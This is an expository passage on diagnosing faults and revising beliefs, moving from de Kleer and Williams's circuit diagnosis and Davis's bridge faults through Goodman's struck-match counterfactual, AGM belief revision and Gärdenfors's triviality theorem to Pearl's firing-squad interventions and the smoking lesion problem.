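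Suppose the engineer can now measure X, Y or Z. De Kleer and Williams give every component a 1 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others, so any particular single fault is 99 times as probable as any particular pair. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the four minimal diagnoses as the only possibilities. {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 0.495, and {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} each have a probability of 0.005.

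The program measures its uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each diagnosis, and the sum runs over all of them. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At the moment H is 1.08 bits, mostly because M1 and A1 are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result and takes the average, weighted by how probable the results are:

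| Measure | Possible results | Expected entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 (probability 0.495) or 6 (0.505) | 0.08 |
| Y | 6 (0.99) or 4 (0.01) | 1.00 |
| Z | 6 (0.995) or 8 (0.005) | 1.04 |

If X is 4, M1 is broken and no uncertainty remains. If X is 6, A1 is the fault with a probability of 0.98, which leaves 0.16 bits of entropy. The expected entropy after measuring X is therefore 0.495 × 0 + 0.505 × 0.16, or about 0.08 bits. Measuring Y or Z would almost certainly give 6, which would not help separate M1 from A1. In de Kleer and Williams's calculation, which includes the larger combinations of faults, X is also the best choice by a wide margin.

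This method looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. Like Dorling's division of blame, it needs probabilities, but an engineer can get failure rates from the manufacturer, whereas Dorling had to guess what a typical astronomer believed.

Even with good probabilities, the most probable diagnosis can be wrong. In one of de Kleer and Williams's examples, M2 and A2 are both broken, and their errors cancel at the second output. The engineer measures X and gets 6, which raises the probability that A1 is the only fault to 0.942 and leaves the true diagnosis, {M2, A2}, below 0.01. De Kleer and Williams suggest that an engineer might stop at a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. With a threshold of 0.9, the engineer would stop here and replace A1, which works. Measuring Y next would give 4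 and show that M2 is broken, and after measuring Z the engineer would give {M2, A2} a probability of 0.970.

### When the circuit diagram is wrong

All these calculations assume that the components are connected as the diagram shows. A splash of solder between two pins can create a connection, called a bridge, that isn't in the diagram. The circuit then gives wrong answers even though every component works.

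Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, saw a dilemma here. Components can affect each other through bridges and heat as well as through wires. If a program allows for every possible path, nearly every component becomes a suspect, and if it leaves one out, there is a whole class of faults it can never find. Davis (1984), in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, recommends "progressive relaxation of underlying assumptions". The program starts with the most restrictive assumptions and gives one up only when it cannot otherwise account for the measurements. Davis's *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (1983) suggests considering faults in this order:

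1. a failure in one place, with the wiring as drawn
2. bridges
3. signals flowing in an unexpected direction
4. several failures at once
5. timing errors
6. mistakes in assembly
7. mistakes in the design

Davis tried the method on a circuit that adds binary numbers, with a separate slice for each digit. It added 21 and 19 and got 36 instead of 40. Under the first assumption there were three suspects, all in or next to the slice for the fours digit. To narrow them down, he had the circuit add 1 and 19, and it got 4 instead of 20. This time the only suspects were in or next to the slice for the sixteens digit. No component was on both lists, so the program dropped the assumption that the wiring was as drawn and began looking for a bridge.

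In this type of chip, two bridged wires both carry 0 whenever either of them should carry 0. The program therefore looked for pairs of wires in which each wire had pulled the other down to 0 in a different test. At a sufficiently detailed level, it found four such pairs. It then checked the board's physical layout and found that only two pairs had wires close enough together for solder to join them. Two more additions ruled out one pair and confirmed the other.

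The bridge connected the wire for the fours digit of the first number to a wire inside the sixteens slice. In the first test, the bridge changed the fours digit from 1 to 0, so the circuit added 17 and 19 and got 36. In the second test, the answer lost its sixteens digit, leaving 4.

The physical layout was useful because a bridge is a small change on the board but not in the circuit diagram, where it links two distant wires. Davis concludes that, in general, engineers should look for a description in which the fault they suspect is a local change. For faults caused by heat, that would be a description of which parts can warm each other.

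Davis starts with the most restrictive assumptions because they leave the fewest suspects. De Kleer and Williams describe his categories as ranked by likelihood, and they add that nobody had developed a theory of such categories. Ranking by restrictiveness and ranking by likelihood can produce different orders. Walker, Lakhani and colleagues report that most defects in chip manufacturing result in bridges, although engineers usually diagnosed them by assuming that a single wire was stuck at 0 or 1. For those chips, ranking by likelihood would put bridges first, but ranking by restrictiveness would still put the stuck wire first. Davis presents his order as only a plausible guess. In effect, it ranks assumptions by how reluctant one should be to give them up, which theorists of belief revision call entrenchment.

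Starting with restrictive assumptions is safe only if they lead to a contradiction when they are false. After the first addition, Davis's program had three plausible suspects and no evidence of a wiring fault. The order of the failure types matters for the same reason. If Davis had put multiple failures ahead of bridges, the program could have explained both tests by two broken slices without ever checking for a bridge.

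### Too many combinations

Five components gave 32 combinations, but fifty would give more than a thousand trillion. De Kleer and Williams found that one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms, so in practice the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of components. In the worst case, however, even the number of minimal diagnoses grows exponentially. *Trust a Few* (2026) notes that finding just one smallest diagnosis, meaning a smallest set that includes a member of every conflict set, is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It is an open question whether one can list all the minimal diagnoses in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the list.

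Recent methods avoid computing every conflict set in advance. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) presents one that works for C programs as well as circuits. The method proposes a smallest set of broken components that includes at least one from each conflict set found so far, then tests that proposal against each observation. If a test fails, the solver returns a new conflict set and the method tries again. For the multipliers and adders, it would first propose that nothing is broken and get back {M1, M2, A1}. It might then propose M2 and get back {M1, M3, A1, A2}, and then propose M1, which fits the observations.

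*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies a similar idea to claims written in ordinary language. Its program looks for conflicts, deletes a small set of claims that resolves every conflict found so far, and then checks whether any remain. A separate procedure judges whether claims are consistent, so the results depend on its judgements. Deleting few claims preserves as much of the collection as possible, but the deleted claims may not be the false ones. In the example in which M2 and A2 were broken, the smallest repair after the first two measurements would have been to blame either M1 or A1 alone.

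### Unknown faults and unwritten assumptions

The General Diagnostic Engine has a model of how each component behaves when it works, but not of how it behaves when it is broken. It can therefore diagnose failures that nobody has seen before, but it can't rule out strange ones. M1 is a suspect because a broken multiplier might turn 3 and 2 into 4. If the engineer knew that M1 could fail only by giving 0, a fault in M1 alone would make the first output 6 instead of the observed value, so M1 could not be the only fault. For the same reason, a correct output does not prove that a component works. The component might fail on other inputs, or another fault might hide its error.

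Listing the possible failures would help, but Hamscher and Davis warn that the list grows quickly for complicated components. Williams (2003) gives each component an "unknown" mode that does not constrain its behaviour. An engineer can add this mode to a list of familiar failures, so the program can consider those failures without assuming the list is complete. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) still leaves faulty behaviour unspecified, with the advantage that the minimal diagnoses represent all the others.

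An unstated assumption is harder to deal with because it cannot appear in a conflict set. De Kleer and Williams assume that measuring a circuit does not disturb it and that components don't fail intermittently. If a component works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, combining measurements from the two days can lead the program to suspect the wrong part. In *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* (1982), Davis, Shrobe and colleagues therefore argued that assumptions about faults should be explicit and that a program should be able to withdraw them.

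Suppose we add W, "the wiring is as drawn", to the assumptions about the multipliers and adders. Both derivations used it, so W joins both conflict sets, and {W} becomes a fifth minimal diagnosis. The program can now diagnose an error in the diagram, but it can't locate the error. Davis's program needed further knowledge about how bridges behave and which pins were adjacent. Davis and Hamscher (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, concluded that engineers understood fairly well how to reason from a model but did not know how to build one for a complex device or choose the right one.

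In *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, Davis gives an example from the second space shuttle mission. Before launch, acidity meters on the fuel cells gave high readings, which engineers regarded as a familiar but unexplained anomaly. During the flight one cell began to fail, and controllers shut it down. They then realised that gas might leak across the cell in this condition and explode. After the mission, engineers found that a small particle had blocked a nozzle and flooded the cell, so the acidity meter had been right. Nobody had anticipated the blockage or the danger of an explosion, but engineers recognised this danger during the flight by reasoning about how the cell worked.

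## The match that was not struck: choosing which beliefs to give up

An engineer with a faulty circuit has a measurement that any diagnosis must fit, but someone who only supposes an action has nothing to measure. She has a set of beliefs and a claim she takes to be false, and she can usually make them consistent in several ways. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the example of a match to illustrate how hard it is to say which way is right.

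### Four ways to make room for a struck match

A camper looks at a match on the table. She believes that nobody has struck it and that it is dry, unlit and surrounded by oxygen. She also believes the law that a dry match lights if someone strikes it in oxygen. Now she supposes that someone struck this match a moment ago.

Clearly she has to set aside "not struck". But that isn't enough, because her other beliefs still entail it. If the match is dry, has oxygen and is unlit, then by the law nobody struck it. She has to give up at least one more belief, and there are four candidates:

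| She gives up | She keeps | What she concludes about the struck match |
|---|---|---|
| unlit | dry, oxygen, the law | It lit. |
| dry | unlit, oxygen, the law | It was damp. |
| oxygen | unlit, dry, the law | It had no oxygen. |
| the law | unlit, dry, oxygen | It was dry, had oxygen and still did not light. |

Nearly everyone chooses the top row and says, "If someone had struck the match, it would have lit," rather than, "If someone had struck the match, it would have been damp." Yet all four rows are consistent, and each requires giving up only one belief besides "not struck".

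Goodman looked for the rule behind this preference, starting from the idea that such a conditional is true if its "then" part follows from its "if" part together with a law and some true statements about the circumstances. The difficulty is deciding which true statements to allow. We can't allow "not struck", which contradicts the supposition, so we might allow only statements consistent with the supposition. But "unlit" is consistent with "struck", since people do strike matches that fail to light. If we allow "unlit" and "oxygen", the law implies that the match was damp. As Chateaubriand (2011) explains, the law supports this conclusion just as well as the usual one. "Dry matches light if struck in oxygen" is logically equivalent to "matches that do not light when struck in oxygen are not dry".

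Goodman therefore required the retained facts to be cotenable with the supposition. A fact is cotenable with a supposition unless the fact would have been false if the supposition had been true. The fact that the match was dry is cotenable with the supposition that it was struck, because striking it would not have made it damp, but the fact that it was unlit is not, because striking it would have lit it.

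This definition gives the right answer only if the camper already knows it. To find out whether the match would have lit, she has to decide whether she may keep "unlit". That depends on whether the match would have stayed unlit if someone had struck it, which is the question she started with. Chateaubriand calls the definition "obviously circular". Goodman saw this himself and admitted that he had no way around it.

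The definition still fairly describes what people do. Anyone who knows what striking a match affects can apply it easily, but the definition can't supply that knowledge.

### The Ramsey test

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested another approach in a footnote published in 1931, after his death. In 1968, Robert Stalnaker turned it into a general procedure, now known as the Ramsey test. To evaluate "if A, then B", you add A hypothetically to your beliefs, adjust the other beliefs as needed for consistency, and check whether B is true according to the adjusted beliefs.

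Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives the example "If the butler did not do it, then the gardener did." A detective should accept this if, on learning that the butler was innocent, she ought to believe that the gardener was guilty.

The test does not mention cotenability, so it avoids Goodman's circle. But it leaves "whatever adjustments" unspecified, so the camper still needs a theory of how to adjust her beliefs.

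### The AGM theory

The most influential such theory is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legislators change legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains the theory in detail.

AGM represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what she is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. There are three ways to change K:

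- Expansion, written K + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer entail it.
- Revision, K \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Revision can be built from the other two, by a formula called the Levi identity:

K \* *p* = (K ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

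To suppose that someone struck the match, the camper first contracts her beliefs by "not struck" and then expands them by "struck". If she expanded without contracting, her beliefs would be inconsistent and, by explosion, would entail everything. Expansion is mechanical, so all the difficulty is in the contraction.

AGM contraction is supposed to lose as little as possible. One way to do this is to find the largest subsets of K that do not entail "not struck", pick the best ones, and keep the beliefs they share. If we consider only the beliefs listed above, these subsets are the four rows of the table. A cautious camper might keep only what all four rows share instead of picking among them. But none of "unlit", "dry", "oxygen" and the law appears in every row, so she would have to give up all of these beliefs.

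How little a contraction should lose is controversial. Under AGM's recovery postulate, removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The encyclopedia describes someone who has read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then finds out that the book was a novel. She stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she should again believe that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, though her only evidence for this was the novel. The dispute doesn't affect the match example, because after removing "not struck" the camper adds "struck" instead of adding "not struck" back.

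### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. The ranking has to respect logic, so if *p* entails *q*, *q* must be at least as entrenched as *p*, because nobody can consistently keep *p* after giving up *q*. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched half, because giving up that half is enough to give up the whole.

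Suppose the camper ranks the law at 3, "dry" and "oxygen" at 2, and "unlit" at 1. Together these four entail "not struck", so "not struck" must rank at least as high as the lowest of them. Let its rank be 1.

The rule for removing *p* is to keep another belief *q* only if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*. Here *p* is "not struck", which has rank 1.

- "Not struck or dry" follows from "dry", so it ranks at least 2, and the camper keeps "dry". She keeps "oxygen" and the law for the same reason.
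- "Not struck or unlit" cannot rank above 1. Combined with the law, "dry" and "oxygen", it entails "not struck", since a struck match would have to be both lit and unlit. If it ranked above 1, "not struck" would follow from beliefs that all ranked above 1, and would have to rank above 1 as well. So the camper gives up "unlit".

She then adds "struck", and the law entails that the match lit.

The calculation also resolves the problem of vacuous truths, which made elementary logic useless to the traveller. Before the contraction, the camper's belief set contained both "if struck, it lit" and "if struck, it stayed unlit" as material conditionals. Afterwards, it contains only the first.

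But if she had ranked "unlit" at 2 and "dry" at 1, the same calculation would remove "dry", and she would conclude that the match was damp.

### Where the order comes from

Gärdenfors thought people should prefer to keep beliefs with more explanatory power, so laws of nature should usually outrank single facts. This rules out the bottom row of the table. But "unlit", "dry" and "oxygen" are all single facts, and the camper still has to choose which of them to give up.

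She might rank them by how sure she is. She can see that the match is unlit, but she believes it is dry only because the box was in her tent. She therefore keeps "unlit", gives up "dry", and concludes that the match was damp. If a friend tells her that he struck the match a minute ago, and she can see that it never burned, she should suspect that it is damp. That conclusion is the right way to complete "If he struck it, ..." but not "If he had struck it, ...". The two sentences differ in the same way as the pair about Oswald.

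The camper therefore needs a different order for each kind of supposition, even though her beliefs are the same. To get the usual answer about the match, she has to rank "unlit" below "dry" on the grounds that striking a match affects whether it is lit but not whether it is dry. Goodman's notion of cotenability already presupposed this distinction.

AGM works very well once beliefs have been ranked by entrenchment. AGM's founders and their successors proved that contracting by entrenchment gives the same results as a quite different procedure, picking the best subsets by an orderly preference. But the theory allows any ranking that respects logic, including one that leads us to give up the belief that the match was dry. Mayo objected that Dorling had turned Duhem's problem into the problem of justifying his probabilities. Much the same objection applies to AGM, which turns Goodman's problem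 into the problem of justifying an entrenchment order.

### What people give up

*Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) reports five experiments on whether people actually favour laws over facts. Some theorists had given physical laws the highest entrenchment, while others thought that observations should come first and that any generalisation was only a hypothesis about them.

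In the first experiment, 120 students each read a rule, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them. One rule was that if an ancient ruin has a protective force field, then aliens called Pylons live in it. The fact was that the tallest ruin has no Pylons, and the conclusion was that it has no force field. The students then learned that the tallest ruin does have a force field, and they chose one of three ways to restore consistency. Only 22 per cent kept the rule and gave up the fact, while 38 per cent gave up the rule and kept the fact, and 40 per cent gave up the rule and became unsure of the fact. Half of the students saw letters and nonsense syllables instead of ruins and aliens, and they kept the rule somewhat more often.

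Two of the three options involved rejecting the rule, so a student choosing at random would have kept it a third of the time. The second experiment gave 43 students only abstract problems, with five options. In some problems the students believed "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, and then learned that *q* was false. In others they believed "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q*, and then learned that *p* was true.

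| Choice | Believed *p*, learned not-*q* | Believed not-*q*, learned *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule, reject the fact | 23% | 26% |
| Reject the rule, keep the fact | 35% | 12% |
| Reject the rule, unsure of the fact | 12% | 16% |
| Reject both | 14% | 2% |
| Unsure of both | 16% | 44% |

Elio and Pelletier's conclusion that people do not entrench rules is fair, but only 30 per cent of the students in the right-hand column rejected the rule. The most common choice was to doubt everything except the new statement. The same three statements conflict in both columns, so the difference in responses must come from which statement came last and how the students had reasoned beforehand.

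The third experiment is closest to the match example, because its rules had more than one condition. In one problem, thirty-five students read that if a photography club receives student fees and also charges dues, then it admits non-students. They learned that a particular club did both, and then that it admitted only students. Given a choice between rejecting the rule and rejecting at least one of the facts, they rejected the rule 82 per cent of the time. I would not put much weight on that figure, because the contradicting information in the photography problem comes from the club's by-laws, which are themselves rules, so it is natural to conclude that the original rule was wrong.

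Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi explained such choices in 2004 by proposing that people represent "if *p* then *q*" mainly by imagining *p* and *q* together. When people learn that *q* is false, this conflicts with what they imagined for the rule but not with what they imagined for *p*, so they tend to reject the rule. They also try to explain how the inconsistency arose. For example, when people are told that a pistol fires if someone pulls the trigger, but that someone pulled the trigger and the pistol did not fire, they tend to say that somebody had unloaded it.

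The pistol example suggests why people are so willing to give up rules. Everyday rules leave out most of their conditions, so someone who rejects "if you pull the trigger, the pistol fires" has usually only noticed an exception. The camper's law includes dryness and oxygen as conditions. If she struck the match and it failed to light, I would expect her to question whether the match was dry or had enough oxygen before she questioned the chemistry.

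Elio and Pelletier also found that people do not make the smallest possible change. In another part of the third experiment, students believed "if *c* then *h*", "if *h* then *m*" and *c*, and so could infer *h* and then *m*. They then learned that *h* was false. They could have kept believing *m*, since nothing contradicted it, but in 81 per cent of cases they chose to be unsure of it because they had lost their reason for believing it, much as a truth maintenance system would.

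The fourth experiment tested several formal definitions of minimal change. In one problem, restated here in terms of lamps, you are told that four lamps are either all on or all off. You then learn that the first is on and the last two are off, and have to decide about the second. One definition favours the outcome in which the fewest lamps differ from the original description. If the lamps were originally all off, only the first has to differ, so the second should be off. Six per cent of the students agreed, and 94 per cent left the second lamp undecided. That seems sensible to me, because the new information refutes the only reason to think that the lamps match.

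This evidence undermines one defence of a fixed entrenchment order, that it simply describes how everyone already reasons. It doesn't settle how people should reason.

### Gärdenfors's triviality theorem

The Ramsey test and AGM seem made for each other. The test defines which conditionals someone accepts by how she would revise her beliefs, and AGM describes how to revise them. It also seems natural to treat an accepted conditional as one more belief in the belief set. In the 1980s Gärdenfors proved that these ideas cannot be combined, except in trivial cases. His proof uses three of AGM's conditions:

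- Success: after revising by A, you believe A.
- Consistency: if your beliefs are consistent and A is consistent, your revised beliefs are consistent.
- Preservation: if A is consistent with your beliefs, you keep all of them.

Lindström illustrates the theorem with the weather in two Swedish cities. Anna believes it is raining in Uppsala and has no opinion about Lund. Björn believes it is snowing in Lund and has no opinion about Uppsala. Clara believes everything Anna believes and everything Björn believes. Let A be the claim that it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund.

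1. A is consistent with Anna's beliefs. By preservation, if she revised by A she would still believe that it is raining in Uppsala. By the Ramsey test, she already accepts "if A, it is raining in Uppsala".
2. In the same way, Björn already accepts "if A, it is snowing in Lund".
3. Clara shares all their beliefs, so she accepts both conditionals. By the Ramsey test, if she revised by A she would believe that it is raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund.
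4. By success, she would also believe A, which denies this. Her revised beliefs would be inconsistent, even though her original beliefs and A were each consistent. This violates the consistency condition.

The assumptions are therefore consistent only if there can't be three people like Anna, Björn and Clara, but any interesting theory of belief has to allow for them.

Gärdenfors thought that we must give up either the Ramsey test or preservation, and there is a case for weakening preservation. Suppose Anna is 95 per cent sure of the rain in Uppsala, thinks snow in Lund is as likely as not, and regards the two as independent. Learning A, that they are not both true, lowers her confidence in the rain to 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.525, or about 90 per cent, by the formula Strevens used for a failed prediction. If she counts something as a belief only when she is at least 92 per cent sure of it, she should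 stop believing in the rain even though A was consistent with everything she believed, and step 1 of the proof fails.

Levi denies that conditionals are ordinary beliefs. He holds that they are neither true nor false, so they do not belong in a belief set. Clara can then share all of Anna's and Björn's beliefs about the weather without adopting their conditionals, and step 3 fails. Lindström objects that Levi's version of the test gives no way to evaluate a conditional inside another conditional, such as "if this match would light if struck, then we should keep it away from the tent".

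Lindström himself keeps conditionals as beliefs but argues that what they express depends on the belief state of the person using them. For example, someone who knows only that Bizet was French can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French," while someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian would say instead that Bizet was Italian. They don't contradict each other, because each describes what follows from what they know. Likewise, "if A, it is raining in Uppsala" expresses one claim for Anna and another for Clara, so Clara can accept the claim Anna makes with it and still reject the sentence when she uses it herself. Lindström proves that on this reading all the conditions can hold together without making belief trivial.

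Levi and Lindström both reject the step in the argument where Clara inherits Anna's conditional along with her facts. I think they are right, because people revise their conditionals even when they keep all their factual beliefs. Lindström gives the example of someone who believes that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand, and then learns that the tree is full of termites. This contradicts none of her beliefs about the tree or the weather, but she should probably give up the conditional. In the same way, a person who has worked out what would happen if she acted has to work it out again when she learns something new.

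### Revision and update

So far the camper has treated "struck" as if it were new information. Lindström warns that the Ramsey test suits conditionals about how we would change our beliefs, but works less well for those about how things would be if the world were different. Conditionals about actions are of the second kind, because an action changes the world.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon separated these cases in 1991, in a paper now available online as *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (2009). They argued that AGM's conditions are right for belief revision, in which someone learns more about an unchanged world, but that belief update, in which the world itself changes, needs different conditions. *A glance at revision and updating in knowledge bases* (Sombé, 1994) draws the same distinction between belief change in a static world and "world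 change" in an evolving one.

In the standard example, you know that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and you don't know which. If somebody looks and tells you that the book is there, you can conclude that the magazine is not. If instead somebody puts the book on the table, you can't conclude anything about the magazine, which may have been there all along.

| What you thought possible | You learn that the book is there | Someone puts the book there |
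|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Only the book | Only the book |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Ruled out | Both |

When you revise, you consider all the possibilities in which the news is true and pick those closest to your beliefs as a whole. Here one of your original possibilities already fits the news, so you discard the other. When you update, you make the smallest change to each original possibility that makes the new fact true, and you keep all the results. Philosophers who study counterfactuals also talk of the closest possibilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two fields have parallel formal structures.

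Update violates preservation. "The book is on the table" was consistent with your belief that the two were not both there, but after the book is moved you no longer hold that belief. Step 1 of Gärdenfors's proof relied on preservation, so the proof doesn't apply to update.

Someone choosing an action should therefore update their beliefs rather than revise them. If you revised your beliefs when deciding whether to put the book on the table, you would conclude that putting it there guarantees that the magazine isn't there, but putting down a book doesn't remove a magazine. The distinction also affects how to interpret the psychological evidence. In their first two experiments, Elio and Pelletier told students that the world was still the same and only knowledge about it had increased, so those results are about revision, even though the paper's title suggests update.

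Update still does not settle what happens to the match. The camper starts from only one possibility, in which the match is dry, unlit and unstruck, and has oxygen. If she treats the law as fixed and looks for the smallest change that makes "struck" true, she can make the match lit, make it damp or take away the oxygen. Each alters one fact besides the striking, so if she counts facts, the three are tied and she would conclude only that one of them happens.

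Attaching times to her beliefs helps a little. "Unlit at noon" is consistent with someone striking the match at a minute past noon, so she can keep that belief. But she also expects the match to be unlit at two minutes past, and to be dry and surrounded by oxygen when someone strikes it. These are all expectations that things will stay as they are, and at least one of them must be false according to the law.

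She can break the tie if she knows that striking a match can light it but does not make it damp or remove the air. She can't get this information from the list of her beliefs or by counting changes. David Lewis tried to recover it with a more careful account of which possibilities are close to the actual world, in which a small miracle lets the act happen. Causal modellers instead write down which facts depend on which, and treat the action as an intervention that sets one of them from outside.

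## The firing squad: treating an action as an intervention

The camper could use her law about matches to reason in any direction, from a strike to a flame or from "no flame" to "damp". Causal modellers mark the direction in which the mechanism works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the method with a firing squad in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (1999). If a court orders the execution, the captain signals, two riflemen, A and B, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The riflemen are accurate and obedient, and nothing else is likely to kill him.

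### Equations with a direction

Let U stand for "the court orders the execution", C for "the captain signals", A and B for "rifleman A fires" and "rifleman B fires", and D for "the prisoner dies". Each is either true or false, and four equations connect them:

- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A or B

These are structural equations, meaning that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. Each equation describes one mechanism, which Pearl assumes could change while the others stayed the same. U has no equation because its causes lie outside the model.

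Suppose the execution has taken place, and we ask what would have happened if A had held his fire. This contradicts what we believe, because the court gave the order, the captain passes on orders and A obeys signals. As with the match, we can restore consistency in several ways:

| We give up | What happens instead | The prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| the court's order | Nobody signals or fires. | lives |
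| C = U | The captain ignores the order, and nobody fires. | lives |
| A = C | The captain signals, and only B fires. | dies |

Pearl always chooses the bottom row. To suppose that A holds his fire, Pearl deletes the equation with A on the left, replaces it with "A = false", and keeps everything else. This is an intervention, written do(A = false). The captain still signals, B still fires and the prisoner still dies. The contradiction is gone because it depended on A obeying the captain, which the model no longer requires.

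An entrenchment order ranks beliefs before anyone makes a supposition, whereas in Pearl's method the supposition determines which belief to give up. If we supposed that B had held his fire, we would delete B = C and keep A = C.

The method also gives the usual answer about the match, that it would have lit if struck. The equation is "lit = struck and dry and oxygen", and neither the match's dryness nor the oxygen depends on the striking. When we set "struck" to true, "dry" and "oxygen" stay true, so "lit" becomes true. The camper no longer has to ask whether she may keep "unlit", because she recalculates that value from the equation. But she has to know that the lighting depends on the other three variables, and not the reverse. Pearl starts from this causal knowledge, whereas Goodman and Lewis hoped to explain conditionals without it.

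Pearl thinks that Lewis's approach needs it too. In 1975, the philosopher Kit Fine used the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" against Lewis. Most people accept the sentence, even though a world in which the button was disconnected is far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis responded by ranking different kinds of similarity, but Pearl considers the ranking an after-the-fact repair that still gives some counterintuitive results.

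Logic alone does not determine the direction of causation. In one circuit, Y is on if X or Z is on, and W is on if Y is off. In another, W is on if X and Z are both off, and Y is on if W is off. Without intervention, the two circuits always show the same values for the same X and Z. But if an engineer forces Y off, W comes on in the first circuit and does not change in the second.

The economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" equations in this way in 1960. Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher left this step out of their 1966 causal account of counterfactuals, and Pearl notes that they ran into unwanted inferences from effects back to causes. Such inferences, for example "if A had not fired, the captain would not have signalled", are called backtracking.

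### Abduction, action, prediction

Someone who arrives after the execution may know only that the prisoner is dead. To work out whether he would have died if A had held his fire, she follows three steps:

1. Abduction: she uses the evidence to infer the background conditions. The prisoner is dead, so somebody fired, so the captain signalled, so the court gave the order. U is true.
2. Action: she replaces A's equation with "A = false".
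3. Prediction: she solves the altered equations with U still true. The captain signals, B fires and the prisoner dies.

She carries over only the value of U from the first step. She can't carry over "the prisoner is dead", because A's shot might have killed him. If her evidence had been that the captain signalled, she could have put it straight into the altered model, since A's shot doesn't affect the signal.

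With probabilities, the steps stay the same. Let the court give the order with probability *p* = 0.5, and let A have a probability *q* = 0.1 of pulling the trigger from nerves, whether or not there is an order. A's equation becomes "A = C or nerves". There are four possible backgrounds:

| Order | Nerves | Probability before | Probability given that the prisoner died | If A had held his fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
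| yes | yes | 0.05 | 0.09 | dies |
| yes | no | 0.45 | 0.82 | dies |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.09 | lives |
| no | no | 0.45 | 0 | lives |

The prisoner dies in the top three rows, which have a total probability of 0.55. He would have lived without A's shot only in the third, so the probability that holding fire would have saved him is:

(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

If she skipped abduction and only set A to false, she would get 0.5, the chance that there was no order. That answer would be correct before the execution, but it doesn't account for the dead body.

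She could not have found the answer with ordinary conditional probability. In this model, if A did not fire, there was no signal, so B did not fire either and the prisoner is alive. The probability that the prisoner is dead and A did not fire is therefore zero, and conditioning on both gives zero divided by zero, the same undefined ratio as in the traveller's case. The intervention avoids this because she conditions on the death in the original model and supposes in the altered model that A did not fire.

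Learning of the death also connects the order with A's nerves, which were independent before. If there was no order, A must have been nervous. In a large model, the program would have to store many such connections. Alexander Balke and Pearl avoided this in 1994 by drawing two copies of the network, one for the actual world and one for the hypothetical, which share their background variables. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, applies the same idea to riflemen who sometimes disobey, copying only the variables that the supposed action could affect.

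### The smoking lesion

It's a mistake to treat something you do as though you had merely observed it. For example, if wet grass means it has rained, and breaking this bottle of water will wet the grass, it follows logically that breaking the bottle means it has rained. The mistake is easy to make in less obvious cases.

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that people's genes might both incline them to smoke and give them lung cancer, so that smoking itself was harmless. He was wrong about smoking, but philosophers turned the idea into a decision problem called the smoking lesion. Suppose half of all people have a lesion. Eighty per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20 per cent of people without it. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, whether or not they smoke, and nobody else does. Someone who would enjoy smoking but doesn't know if she has the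 lesion is deciding whether to smoke.

Among smokers, 80 per cent have the lesion, so the conditional probability of cancer given smoking is 40 per cent. Among non-smokers, 20 per cent have the lesion, so the conditional probability is 10 per cent. To treat smoking as an intervention, we delete the equation by which the lesion influences smoking. A person's chance of having the lesion then stays at 50 per cent, and her chance of cancer is 25 per cent whether or not she smokes.

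Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act that would be the best news. She values each act *a* by adding up the values *u* of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities conditional on the act:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*)

Causal decision theory tells her to choose the act that would have the best effects. In Pearl's notation, she replaces P(*o* | *a*) with P(*o* | do(*a*)). If smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −100, the results are:

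| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 − 40 = −39 | 1 − 25 = −24 |
| Do not smoke | −10 | −25 |

On these figures, the evidential theory advises her not to smoke and the causal theory advises her to smoke.

The causal theorist's best argument is that the woman either already has the lesion or doesn't, and in both cases she is better off by 1 if she smokes. A friend who had seen her scan and wanted the best for her would tell her to smoke no matter what it showed. If she abstains, she gives up a pleasure to get good news about something she cannot change.

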